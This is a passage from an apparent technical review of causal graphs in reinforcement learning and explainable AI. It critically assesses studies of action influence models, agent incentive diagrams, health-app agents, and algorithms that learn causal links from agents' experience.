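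A missing arrow is worse, because nothing alerts the auditor to it. Mazhar and Galhotra say that a path absent from the graph goes untested. If the lender's auditor forgets that the address affects the commute, the model passes. In their experiment, deleting the arrow from the feature to its most influential effect hid no faulty models. But the feature reached the predictions by 66 routes on the insurance network and 47 on the medical one, so many remained after the deletion, whereas the loan example has only one indirect route. Mazhar and Galhotra advise practitioners to draw any arrow that is in doubt. They did not test deliberately deceptive errors, and a company that draws the graph for its own audit has a reason to leave arrows out, so it matters that outsiders can read the graph and add to it.

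The advice to draw doubtful arrows suits an audit better than an explanation. A graph with all 42 possible arrows in Build-Marine would leave out no causal link, but it wouldn't show readers which variables actually affect which.

### Answering "why" and "why not" from a given graph

The action influence model of Madumal and colleagues is a full example of what a system can do with a hand-drawn causal graph. Their StarCraft agent has four actions, and each arrow in the graph is associated with one of them.

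An algorithm then fits the equations while the agent trains. It stores the state, action, reward and next state of every step. It draws random batches of these records and, for each record, updates only the equations for the action taken. For example, a step in which the agent built a supply depot updates one equation, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the final variables, which stand for the agent's rewards. Here the chain runs from depots to the size of the army, and then to enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed. For longer chains, the program keeps only the first variable, the ones just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves, because a list of every step could overwhelm the listener.

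To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the chains of the chosen and rejected actions. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and an army of 22, and it has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The program constructs the state in which, according to the model, the agent would have chosen barracks. This state differs only in having three depots instead of one. The program keeps only that difference and uses a template to produce the explanation that a supply depot is the more desirable choice because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

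An auditor can follow nearly all of this, but the number three is hard to trace. Under the formal definition, the program keeps the variables upstream of the rejected action at their present values and simulates the ones downstream. Depots are not downstream of barracks in the chain, so the three is presumably what the fitted equation for depots gives for 12 workers. The finished sentence leaves out both numbers, so a listener who gets only that sentence cannot tell what would have changed the decision.

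Madumal and colleagues tested the fitted models by using them to predict the agent's next action in six tasks. Their program uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, then computes the difference from the current value. It guesses the action whose equation gives the largest difference, because they reason that a near-optimal agent takes the action with the biggest effect. They call this an approximation. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for three ways of fitting the equations.

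| Task | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (2 actions) | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar (3 actions) | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi (6 actions) | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander (4 actions) | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker (continuous actions) | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II (4 actions) | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

The model cannot handle continuous actions accurately, which explains the poor result for BipedalWalker. The StarCraft figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action. If an agent did the same thing in nine steps out of ten, someone who always guessed that action would be right 90 per cent of the time. The comparison also varies the kind of regression but keeps the same graph, so it does not show whether the arrows are right. Madumal and colleagues say that people can check their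 assumed causal directions against data, and they acknowledge that needing a graph in advance is a weakness. They also ran a study with 120 people to see whether the explanations help, but neither test settles whether the explanations reflect the agent's policy.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A hand-drawn graph can also be used to predict what training will encourage an agent to do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special variables for the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram contains no numbers, and the conclusions follow from the arrows alone.

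In one example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy can be forced to respond to a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the variable to the decision and the observation at the end of that path is useful given everything else the agent observes. Race meets both conditions through the school, so the model may have an incentive to treat applicants of different races differently even though race is not one of its inputs. Gender meets only the first condition. If the university removes the school from the model's inputs, the incentive regarding race disappears.

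The theorem also implies that whenever both conditions hold, some set of mechanisms that fits the diagram produces the incentive, though other sets may not. A diagram alone can therefore rule out an incentive, but confirming that one exists requires knowing the mechanisms. The results cover a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and they describe optimal policies, which training does not always find.

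The conclusions depend on how the expert draws the causal diagram. If gender did affect grades in a way that the school does not capture, the diagram would need another arrow, which could create an incentive to discriminate by gender. Everitt and colleagues also consider a system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. If the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, the system can have an incentive to change opinions. Reversing the arrow between opinions and clicks, so that clicking on a post changes the user's mind, removes that incentive. Because posts affect both opinions and clicks, the two diagrams are Markov equivalent, and passive records of the three variables fit both equally well.

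Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, complain that modellers often assume such a diagram without much justification, and propose experiments to check it. They start from a definition of an agent as, roughly, something that would behave differently if its behaviour had different consequences.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the chosen way with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten and lets the mouse learn this. If the mouse starts choosing left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese usually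 is. The mouse should also switch to left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four. The experimenter records these dependences as arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an algorithm can work out from such arrows which variables are decisions and which are the utilities that the decisions serve.

The change has to last long enough for the mouse to adapt. If the experimenter moves the cheese in one trial without warning, the mouse chooses as before, and the trial shows only how the cheese's position affects what the mouse gets.

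This definition makes the test hard to run in reinforcement learning. A finished policy, whose parameters no longer change, would keep choosing right even after the cheese had moved, so it is generally not an agent. The agent is the policy together with the training process that produced it. To find out whether the recommender picks posts for their effect on opinions, an engineer would have to build a version of the environment in which opinions do not affect clicks, retrain the system there, and see whether it picks different posts. That is feasible in a simulation but hardly so with real users. The experiments also require a list of variables and some way to measure and set each of them.

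### Expert graphs in health apps

Designers of health apps have a practical reason to start from an expert's graph, because one user supplies very little data. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion such as a ten-minute walk. Its next planned version will run for 36 weeks, or 1,260 decisions per person. A daily survey of the user's commitment to being active provides the reward, which all five decisions may affect.

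Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, use a graph from experts in which a suggestion can increase the user's steps over the next half hour but can also make the user tire of the app. A designer can work out from the graph what the agent has to remember. Earlier days affect today only through yesterday's commitment and yesterday's engagement with the app, so the agent can forget everything else about them. Within the day, it needs the suggestions already sent, the steps that followed each decision, and the steps just before the present one. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the graph is right, a state that preserves all the relevant history allows a policy at least as good as any other state they consider would allow.

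They tested the design on simulated users built from the data of 42 participants in an earlier HeartSteps trial. Their algorithm collected more reward than four alternatives in six of seven versions of the simulation. In the seventh, suggestions helped so much that sending one nearly every time was close to optimal, and simpler methods did about as well. Leaving the step counts out of the state gave worse results in every version, which is expected because suggestions in the simulation work mainly through walking.

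Three of the seven versions deliberately contradict the expert's graph. In one, yesterday's commitment affects engagement; in another, suggestions affect commitment directly; and in the third, yesterday's commitment and engagement affect how much the user walks before a suggestion. The algorithm still did best, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it is robust to errors in the graph. Their explanation limits that conclusion, however. The algorithm learns the value of each action without modelling the links, and the state consists of the same variables in all three versions, so the design could tolerate these errors. If a long walk made users sore two days later, the state would lack a variable that the agent needs, and the three tests do not measure how much that would reduce the reward.

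In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), Liu, Cho and colleagues rely more heavily on an expert's graph. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one whose arrows never form a loop.) They designed their agent for a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients, about 75 of whom will receive its suggestions up to twice a day from Monday to Saturday. The outcome is a weekly questionnaire on how patients feel about being active, which some will not fill in. Each week's 12 decisions therefore share one reward. The team used the same graph to choose the state, estimate missing answers, represent both the benefit and the burden of a suggestion, and divide the credit for a week's result among the 12 decisions.

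The burden takes effect slowly. An unwelcome suggestion lowers the patient's opinion of the app by the following week, which affects the patient's feelings about exercise a week later. To give the agent earlier feedback, the designers add γe′ − e to the weekly reward, where e is the app's estimated usefulness to the patient this week, e′ is the same estimate for next week, and γ is the discount factor of 0.9. If the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this term immediately lowers the reward by 0.23. A second addition splits the weekly reward among the decisions according to what followed each one, such as the number of steps in the next four hours.

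Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the agent in a simulator built from the data of 28 participants in an earlier trial. The agent did no better than a program that sent suggestions at random when it had neither addition or only the first. With both, it did slightly better than random in the main version of the simulator and clearly better when the designers strengthened the benefit of suggestions. Another idea from the graph was to estimate the value of each week's starting point separately, since the past affects the future only through that point. This did not help, and it did slight harm where effects were weak.

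The comparison does not show what the expert's graph contributed, because every learning agent in it used the graph to choose its state. The simulator also follows the graph, which favours agents designed around it. The simulator reproduced the earlier trial fairly well, with 90 to 98 per cent of the measurements inside its 95 per cent ranges, but Liu and colleagues had built it from the same data. They leave the effects of a wrong graph to future work.

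### When experts judge a learned graph

Experts can also judge a graph that an algorithm has produced. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, did this for a robot that helps people with dementia talk about their memories. Their simulated patient has 18 possible states, which combine the relevance of the last answer, the patient's mood, and whether the patient is confused. They let the robot act at random, recorded what happened, and ran a causal discovery algorithm on the records. Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia then confirmed that the resulting graph agreed with their field's knowledge and suggested refinements to the list of states.

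The estimated effects look sensible too. When a patient in a neutral mood is confused and gives an irrelevant answer, explaining the question raises the expected reward by 4.3 compared with asking an easy one. Comforting a confused, unhappy and silent patient raises it by 2.3, while comforting a patient in a good mood lowers it by 5 to 7.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The nurses judged a finished graph, and it is probably easier to accept a plausible arrow than to notice a missing one. A stricter comparison would have the nurses draw their own graph first, then measure how many arrows the two graphs share. The data also came from a simulation, so the nurses were in effect confirming that its programmers had written reasonable rules.

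Zhao and colleagues then used the graph to suggest some of the robot's actions during training. In the most successful version, the graph's share of the actions gradually fell from 70 to 20 per cent, while the share chosen by ordinary reinforcement learning rose from 20 to 70 per cent. The remaining actions were random. This robot learned faster than one trained without the graph, which caught up later. But when the graph continued to suggest actions after training, the robots that used it earned less reward and had more bad sessions than the robot trained without it. This is probably because the estimated effects cover only the reward of a single step, whereas the robot trained without the graph had also learned to account for later rewards. Zhao and colleagues recommend phasing the graph out before deployment. The robot would then choose its actions from a table of learned values, without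 using the graph that the nurses approved.

### Writing the mechanisms down as well

In the action influence model, people draw the causal links and regression estimates the numbers. Wang and colleagues at Sobey Media Intelligence, a company laboratory, also specify the form of the mechanisms by hand. In their forecaster, SD-GWM, each variable has a fixed rule for how it develops on its own, and each link has a fixed rule for what one variable passes to another. Calibration can adjust only permitted constants, such as how fast a stretch of river drains. A neural network can then add a correction, limited by a cap ε. The system converts the network's output z to ε tanh(z/ε), which is close to z when z is small. With a cap of 0.05, an output of 0.03 becomes about 0.027, and an output of 1 becomes 0.05. A last step replaces any impossible state, such as a negative river flow, with a possible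 one.

When a system records what each of its parts contributes, an auditor can use those records to find faults. Wang and colleagues planted six kinds of fault in a synthetic system, including a missing link, a wrong delay and a wrong constant. A program used the system's records to test one repair at a time and find which reduced the error most. This identified the fault every time, whereas choosing the place with the largest error succeeded in a third of cases and guessing in a tenth. But the program's list of candidate repairs included the right one, and Wang and colleagues say that the result does not extend to unforeseen faults.

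Wang and colleagues also compared SD-GWM's forecasts with those of neural networks and simpler methods. On a simulated city with 36 floods to learn from, SD-GWM's error half an hour ahead was about a third of that of the best alternative, a linear model. They built the simulated city themselves, and they attribute part of the advantage to declared rules that match it. On real river flow at five stations in the Potomac basin, the result depended on the weather. During 29 calm days, a forecast of no change had an error of 23 cubic feet per second at 90 minutes, compared with 29 for SD-GWM. Over 13 months that included extreme floods, SD-GWM's error was 108, the no-change forecast's was 892, and the neural networks' errors ranged from 2,261 to 3,007.

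Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that declared structure holds up better when conditions change, though they note that the longer record also differs in the amount of training data. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The error of a no-change forecast normally grows at longer horizons, and in the calm period it rose from 13 at 15 minutes to 23 at 90. In the long record it was already 870 at 15 minutes and hardly higher at 90, which is odd for floods that rise over hours.

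The learned correction helps when the declared rules are wrong. It halved the error in a test where Wang and colleagues deliberately declared a spring 25 per cent too weak. But when the declared rules were already close to the truth, it doubled the error on a water network and quadrupled it on a power grid. Wang and colleagues disclose that the grid data came from a simulation that uses the same family of equations as the forecaster, so the good result on the grid without the correction is not an independent test of those equations.

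The researchers fixed their configurations and criteria before looking at the test results, and published the unfavourable results with the rest. However, nobody outside the laboratory had a copy of the plan, and the researchers concede that fixing the criteria does little to restrict people who design both the synthetic data and the model.

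## Simulated experiments that learn the links between named variables

Even people who know a system well leave links out of its causal graph. The list of arrows for Build-Marine came directly from the rules of the game and covered only six variables, but it still lacked three arrows into money. Larger systems are harder because somebody has to decide about every possible link, and there are 182 among 14 variables and 89,700 among 300. In some environments no expert knows the rules, and Yu and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the graph from experience. An algorithm can test every pair in the same way, including pairs that nobody would have thought to connect.

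### Causal confusion and early remedies

Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a failure of this method that has strongly influenced research on discovery in this field. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program trained on video that shows the light can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. On the road, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A program that never saw the light drives better, even though it had less information. The paper's remedy is to train one policy that can work with many candidate causal graphs, then pick the right graph with a small number of interventions, either by querying the expert or by letting the program drive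 and measuring how well it does.

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) rewarded an agent for actions that would expose a wrong link in its current causal model. In a small grid world, data from this agent gave better causal graphs than data from random play or from an agent that pursued the ordinary reward.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Zizhao Wang, Xuesu Xiao and colleagues, 2022) and *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Wenhao Ding, Haohong Lin and colleagues, 2022) brought causal discovery into world models. Both systems test which current variables each variable's next value depends on and predict it from those alone, mainly so that predictions hold up in unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues used similar tests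 to produce graphs for people to read.

### Testing every pair

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues draws an arrow from a current variable to a variable at the next step if the second still depends on the first when all the other current variables are held fixed. For Build-Marine this takes 42 tests, one for each possible arrow. The tests use a procedure called Fast CIT, which, roughly, trains decision trees to predict the next variable with and without the candidate cause and checks whether including it improves the predictions. If the improvement would be unlikely to arise by chance, the algorithm draws the arrow. It repeats the tests every few rounds of training, so the graph can change as the agent gathers experience.

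A neural network then fits the mechanism of each next variable, using only that variable's parents. The network has to represent the fact that some links matter only under certain actions. It does this with attention, a way of computing how much weight each input receives. Training gives each state variable a list of numbers called a key, and the chosen action determines a second list called a query. The product of key and query is a score sᵢ for each parent, and the network converts the scores into weights:

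wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

The action gets the rest of the weight. Suppose that, in the equation for marines, barracks score 2 and workers score −1 when the action is an order for marines. Barracks then get a weight of 0.84, workers 0.04 and the action 0.11. The network adds up the inputs' contributions using these weights and converts the sum into a probability distribution for the next number of marines.

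An arrow counts under a given action only if its weight exceeds a cut-off, so one learned graph yields a separate graph for each action, as in the action influence model, without the data being divided by action. Dividing the data would leave fewer records for each graph and is impossible when actions are continuous, like an engine's throttle.

### From a graph to an explanation

To explain why the agent ordered supply depots, the program simulates the next few steps with the causal model and the agent's policy. It lays out the variables of each step in order and draws the arrows that apply under that step's action. At the first step, it leaves out arrows into variables that the explained action does not affect. The resulting explanation, which Yu and colleagues call a causal chain, includes every path from the starting state to a reward.

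In the example, the order raises the number of depots from 7 to 11 and lowers money from 505 to 330. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 3 and then 6, and after four steps the agent has six marines and a reward of 6. A shorter version includes only the depots and the six marines that follow. To answer "why not something else?", the program also simulates the rejected action and reports where the two chains differ.

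Yu and colleagues interpret the chain as showing that the agent builds depots to unlock barracks and to supply the marines. The first reason does not fit the example, because barracks require only one depot and this agent already had seven. The arrow from depots to barracks correctly describes a rule of the game, but the four extra depots did not make the new barracks possible. The method cannot detect this because its attention weights depend on the action and not on the state, so it gives depots the same weight whether the player has seven or none. Simulating the same game without the order would better test what the order achieved.

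Using attention without causal discovery gave worse explanations. When Yu and colleagues let every variable affect every other, the network put a weight of about 0.78 on the game clock as a cause of the number of supply depots. This produced the explanation that the number of depots becomes 4 because the time is 140. The clock predicted the number of depots well because the agent always built more as the game went on. In the discovered graph, the clock affects only itself.

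### How accurate the learned links are

Nobody compared the Build-Marine graph with a true one. Yu and colleagues instead measured accuracy in a small artificial environment they wrote, with five state variables and four actions. One variable rises by about 1 at each step and another by 5 to 20, depending on the action, so the two are strongly correlated although neither affects the other. The full method classified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action reached 97.0 per cent, and attention without a discovered graph reached 90.0 per cent.

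Five current variables, five next variables and four actions give 100 possible dependencies, of which 26 are real according to the published equations. If the score counts all 100, a graph with no arrows would get 74 per cent, so the reported percentages are closer to a trivial answer than they look. The full method's lead over separate graphs is about two dependencies in a hundred, in an environment designed to contain misleading correlations. The result supports the method, but it comes from a test with five variables, simple equations and no hidden causes.

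The learned model was also good enough to train agents. Yu and colleagues compared it with two dense models, in which every variable may affect every variable at the next step, and with learning without a model. Agents with any of the models learned faster than those without in CartPole and in a version of LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing exercise, and ended with more marines in Build-Marine. The sparse causal model earned about as much reward as the dense ones in all three environments, even though it left out most of the links.

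### A readable graph or an accurate one

A lower threshold for the independence test demands stronger evidence for each arrow, so the graph is easier to read but usually predicts less accurately. (One sentence in the main text of the paper has the direction reversed, but the theorem in its appendix is clear.)

Yu and colleagues used lenient thresholds when training agents: 0.1 for CartPole, 0.15 for Build-Marine, 0.3 for LunarLander with four discrete actions and 0.4 for LunarLander with continuous throttles. If the test's error rates are accurate, a threshold of 0.4 puts a false arrow between 40 per cent of the unlinked pairs. Even 0.15 is likely to add two or three false arrows to a graph like Build-Marine's, where about 17 of the 42 possible arrows should be absent.

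For the published explanation of the continuous lander, Yu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05 and fitted a new model to 150,000 samples from a trained policy. The published graph was therefore stricter than the one used to train agents on the same task. They present it as an advantage that one model can both train an agent and explain it, but of their two worked explanations, only the one for Build-Marine uses the same model for both. An auditor should ask for the threshold along with the graph, and preferably for graphs at several thresholds.

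### The missing link from workers to money

The graph learned for Build-Marine wrongly lacks the link from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, and the training schedule makes their explanation plausible. The agent took 120 real steps in each of 200 rounds, or 24,000 in all, while learning to maximize marine production. To find the link, the algorithm needs steps that match in depots, barracks, marines, money, clock and action but differ in workers, and an agent that settles early on a fixed number of workers provides very few of these.

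A learned graph therefore depends partly on what the agent tried. A missing arrow may mean that one variable has no effect on another, or that the agent never varied the first variable enough to detect an effect, and the finished graph doesn't show which. An expert's graph has omissions too, but the expert can at least say which pairs they considered.

The omission may also reinforce itself. In the simulated experience that trains the policy, a new worker costs money and never earns any. This training does little to encourage building workers, so the agent gathers even less evidence about them. Yu and colleagues did not test for such a loop, and the agent's rewards did not reveal a problem, since they were close to those with the dense models. A designer could break the loop by ordering workers at random in some games or by rewarding the agent for testing doubtful links, as Volodin, Wichers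 and Nixon did.

The same thing happened in LunarLander, where the algorithm found no causes for the variable that records whether the craft is at rest. Yu and colleagues first attribute this to a policy that gave too few opportunities to reveal the causes, then conclude that coming to rest is not important to the agent. This conclusion does not follow. The task rewards the agent for coming to rest, and having few informative records of an event is poor evidence that the agent does not pursue it.

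People noticed the missing link in Build-Marine because the variables have names and the game is familiar. In an industrial plant that nobody fully understands, people could easily mistake the same gap for evidence that no link exists. Researchers could help by publishing, for each missing link, how much the supposed cause varied in the data while the other variables stayed roughly the same. Auditors could then distinguish links that the data count against from links that the agent never tested.

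### Estimating effects instead of testing independence

Zhang and colleagues designed CausalXRL partly for games in which one player commands many units at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research in which two players gather resources, build barracks and train Light, Heavy and Ranged soldiers. Because many units act at every step, attaching a causal link to a single action makes little sense. CausalXRL instead searches for links between counts, such as the number of allied barracks and the number of enemy Heavy units.

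The system treats every ordered pair of variables like a small medical trial, in which one variable is the treatment, the other is the outcome, and the remaining variables are background characteristics. It fits a sum of many small regression trees (BART) to predict how much the outcome will change by the next record. It then compares the predictions for a high and an average value of the treatment, with the background unchanged. For a count, "high" means one standard deviation above average. BART also provides a range of uncertainty for the difference, and the system draws a link if nearly the whole range lies on one side of zero.

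Zhang and colleagues emphasise the speed of their method, CausalXRL, which examines about n² pairs for n variables. They put the worst case for methods based on independence tests at n^(k+2), where k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. With 14 variables and k = 3, the figures are 196 for CausalXRL and about 540,000 for the worst case of the other methods. In MicroRTS-Lite, a simplified version of the game, CausalXRL took 0.5 seconds, compared with 20.9 for PC and 7.4 for FCI. PC, a standard algorithm, starts with every pair of variables connected and deletes a link whenever holding some set of other variables fixed makes the pair independent. FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes.

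The comparison omits the method of Yu and colleagues, the closest earlier system. PC is slow in the worst case because it tries many sets of variables to hold fixed. Their method holds all the other variables fixed at once and needs only one test per pair, so its number of tests also grows as n². The 0.5-second runtime leaves less than three milliseconds for each of the 182 pairs. That is surprisingly little time to fit a BART model, so the timing may omit some of the fitting.

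Zhang and colleagues tested whether the links describe the agent's behaviour by using them to predict its actions in four environments, including PongDuel, a two-player version of the video game Pong.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model (% correct) | Decision tree (% correct) | CausalXRL (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
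| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

In CartPole, an ordinary decision tree predicted actions better than CausalXRL's causal model, but CausalXRL led by 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points in the three larger environments. People can also read a small decision tree, so in a simple task a causal graph is worth using only if it offers something besides action prediction.

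It is not clear that the causal links produced this lead. The predictions come from BART models, which are more flexible than a single tree, and the comparison does not include a BART model that uses all the variables without a graph. The test data also include only cases in which the causal model gave the action at least one cause. The score therefore excludes cases in which the model gave the action no cause, although an auditor would want to know about errors such as a missing cause.

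### The assumption behind the effects

A BART model estimates a causal effect only if the background characteristics include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that their variables include all the relevant ones. But experts chose those variables because people can understand them. The full state of MicroRTS is a 16-by-16 grid with 27 features in each cell, or 6,912 numbers, and the experts reduced it to counts of units, which omit the units' positions. If the enemy's soldiers are close to the base, a player may train more Ranged units and also kill more enemies because those soldiers are within reach. An analysis based only on counts could attribute the kills to the Ranged units.

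The researchers did notice one such confounder. Many counts rise together as a game goes on, so they added elapsed time to the variables during training. They then removed it from the situation-specific graphs they show to people, to avoid misinterpretation. This makes the graphs tidier but hides an adjustment that the remaining links depend on.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how a group of experts can choose the variables. The experts propose variables independently, debate disputed ones while watching the relevant game clips, and vote. A variable qualifies if it is observable, clearly defined, plausibly relevant to behaviour or outcomes, and not redundant. The procedure protects against one person's blind spots, but its criteria don't require the experts to look for confounders, which affect both the cause and the effect in a proposed link. A confounder could be excluded as unobservable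 and still distort the results.

Zhang and colleagues did not check the learned links against the rules of MicroRTS, but their sensitivity analysis makes a partial check possible. They drew the graph at three levels of strictness, using uncertainty ranges of 90, 95 and 99 per cent, with 95 as the default. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent removed five links, including those from the allied base to allied workers and from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units. Both are rules of the game, since only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavy units, so the default graph lacks at least two true links. Moving to 99 per cent removed three more, including a pair of negative links between allied Heavy and Ranged units that the researchers interpret as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

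### Discovered, annotated and true structure

If discovery works, an agent with a discovered graph should do nearly as well as one with the true graph, and both should do better than an agent with neither. Song and Cai make part of this comparison using CausalCompose, their system for finding links between the modules of a language-model agent.

The full method also controls the agent. The language model proposes an action, and the system checks the action's prerequisites in the graph and predicts its effects. If a prerequisite is missing or the effects conflict, the system sends the action back for revision. After execution, it compares the result with the prediction and passes the difference to the next step.

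Song and Cai tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on τ-bench, in which an agent uses software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the annotated versions, people specified the structure.

| What the agent had | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Predictions from past sequences, no causal structure | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
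| Annotated structure, no control | 45.5 | 38.1 | 19.1 |
| Annotated structure | 42.5 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| True structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose, full method | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true structure barely helped on ALFWorld, where the difference between 42.5 and 41.8 per cent is one task out of 134. On the airline tasks, an agent with the true structure did worse than one with no causal structure. Song and Cai conclude that having the correct structure does not guarantee that an agent can use it to choose actions.

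The full method did best in every setting, but it also adds control and gives the language model different instructions, so its lead does not show that discovered structure is better than true structure, which would be surprising. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. One variant with a complete prompt scored 54.3 per cent on the shop tasks and 38.6 on the airline tasks, and removing what the researchers call the constraint verb cut these scores to 48.6 and 27.8. Judging by the two annotated versions, control by itself helped in the shop setting and hurt in the other two. Isolating the effect of discovery would require running the full method with both the discovered graph and the true one, but the main results include no such comparison. They also have no row for discovered structure without the additions.

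The few direct comparisons are small. On APIBank, a test of software tools, agents given sequence predictions succeeded in 3.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 4.6 per cent for those given the discovered structure and 5.7 per cent for those given the true one. The order is as expected, but the percentages match only 7, 9 and 11 successes in 194 tasks. On τ-bench, agents completed 45 per cent of a set of tasks with either the discovered or the true structure. When Song and Cai highlighted the current goal in the prompt, without changing either graph, success rose to 60 per cent with the discovered structure and 75 per cent with the true one. So the graph's presentation made a bigger difference than its correctness, which mattered only once the agent's attention was on the relevant part. Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise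 rankings. With 134 tasks, each ALFWorld percentage has a standard error of about four points from chance alone.

The researchers also measured recovery of the links directly. On 140 recorded runs, the complete pipeline recovered every link with no false ones, for 4.5 cents. A version that worked from the raw records found only a fifth of the true links, and a third of the links it proposed were wrong. In an artificial system, the score for recovered links rose from 0 to 0.889 out of 1 as the number of interventions grew. These results are the clearest evidence in the study that discovery works, but they come from settings where the researchers could set and observe everything relevant.

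Correct structure also often failed to help a different kind of agent. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) starts from a known causal graph over time and derives the smallest set of past and present variables that an agent needs for optimal decisions. When a deep reinforcement learning agent received only these variables, its performance often failed to improve and sometimes fell. Xu, Maasch and Gan suggest that neural networks learn better with some redundant information. Their method lets the network select from histories of several lengths but always keeps the variables that the graph marks as necessary. It performed as well as or better than selection without the graph. A short list of causes may therefore be useful to a person but not be the best input for training an agent quickly, even when the graph is correct.

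### Random actions and better graphs

Exploration explains one missing link in Build-Marine, and a larger experiment deliberately varied the amount of exploration. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied groups of agents that have to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Agents with a shared plan create misleading patterns. If two cars start moving when a light turns green, a model may learn that the first car's movement causes the second's. Ghosh replaced a proportion σ of trained agents' actions with random ones, from almost none to almost all.

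Discovery used PCMCI+, a method for time series. PC treats records as independent draws, but successive moments of a game resemble each other, which can create false links. PCMCI and its extension PCMCI+ first find each variable's likely causes at earlier times, then test each link while holding the likely causes of both variables fixed. Ghosh compared PC and PCMCI on Tic-Tac-Toe, where the true graph follows from the rules. PCMCI's error fell quickly with 100 games in which a quarter of the moves were random. PC failed to settle on a graph with ten games, and it still made errors after a million entirely random games.

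Part of this advantage may come from how Ghosh used the results. The PCMCI version gives each link a weight that depends on its p-value, p, rather than deciding whether the link exists. With the settings for Tic-Tac-Toe, the weight is 0.05/(0.05 + p), so a p-value of 0.001 gives a weight of 0.98, one of 0.05 gives 0.5, and one of 0.5 gives 0.09. This softens the consequences of borderline cases, which helps prediction. But a reader who wants to know whether one variable affects another gets only a weight, and somebody still has to choose a cut-off before drawing the graph.

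In all three coordination tasks, the error in the learned graph fell as σ rose, with two, three or four agents and whether or not the agents could see everything. Ghosh measured this error by comparing the eigenvalues of the learned and true matrices of links, numbers that summarise a matrix as a whole. The measure does not depend on how the agents are labelled, which is convenient when they are interchangeable, but it can miss serious mistakes. For example, if depots and barracks each affect their own next value and depots also affect barracks, both eigenvalues of the matrix are 1. Reversing or deleting the link between the two variables leaves both eigenvalues at 1. An auditor would need a count of wrong links, which Ghosh defines but does not use for the main result.

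Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a learned graph is right. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, with a rank correlation of 0.62. When Ghosh compared only models with the same σ, the correlation disappeared, and a network without any graph predicted as well as one with a graph. The pooled correlation arose because random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions.

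The graph did matter in some conditions. When agents saw only part of a room and Ghosh stretched its layout, the model with a graph had about half the error of the one without. A deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none, raising the typical error by a factor of 1.16 to 17.9, depending on the environment. Random actions also had limits. When Ghosh rearranged the space, error grew to 5.3 times its original level for models trained on more data from random actions, compared with 1.9 times for models trained on almost none. Too much randomness can also destroy the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn about, because agents that move at random rarely manage to pass each other in a corridor.

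### What a known graph cannot test

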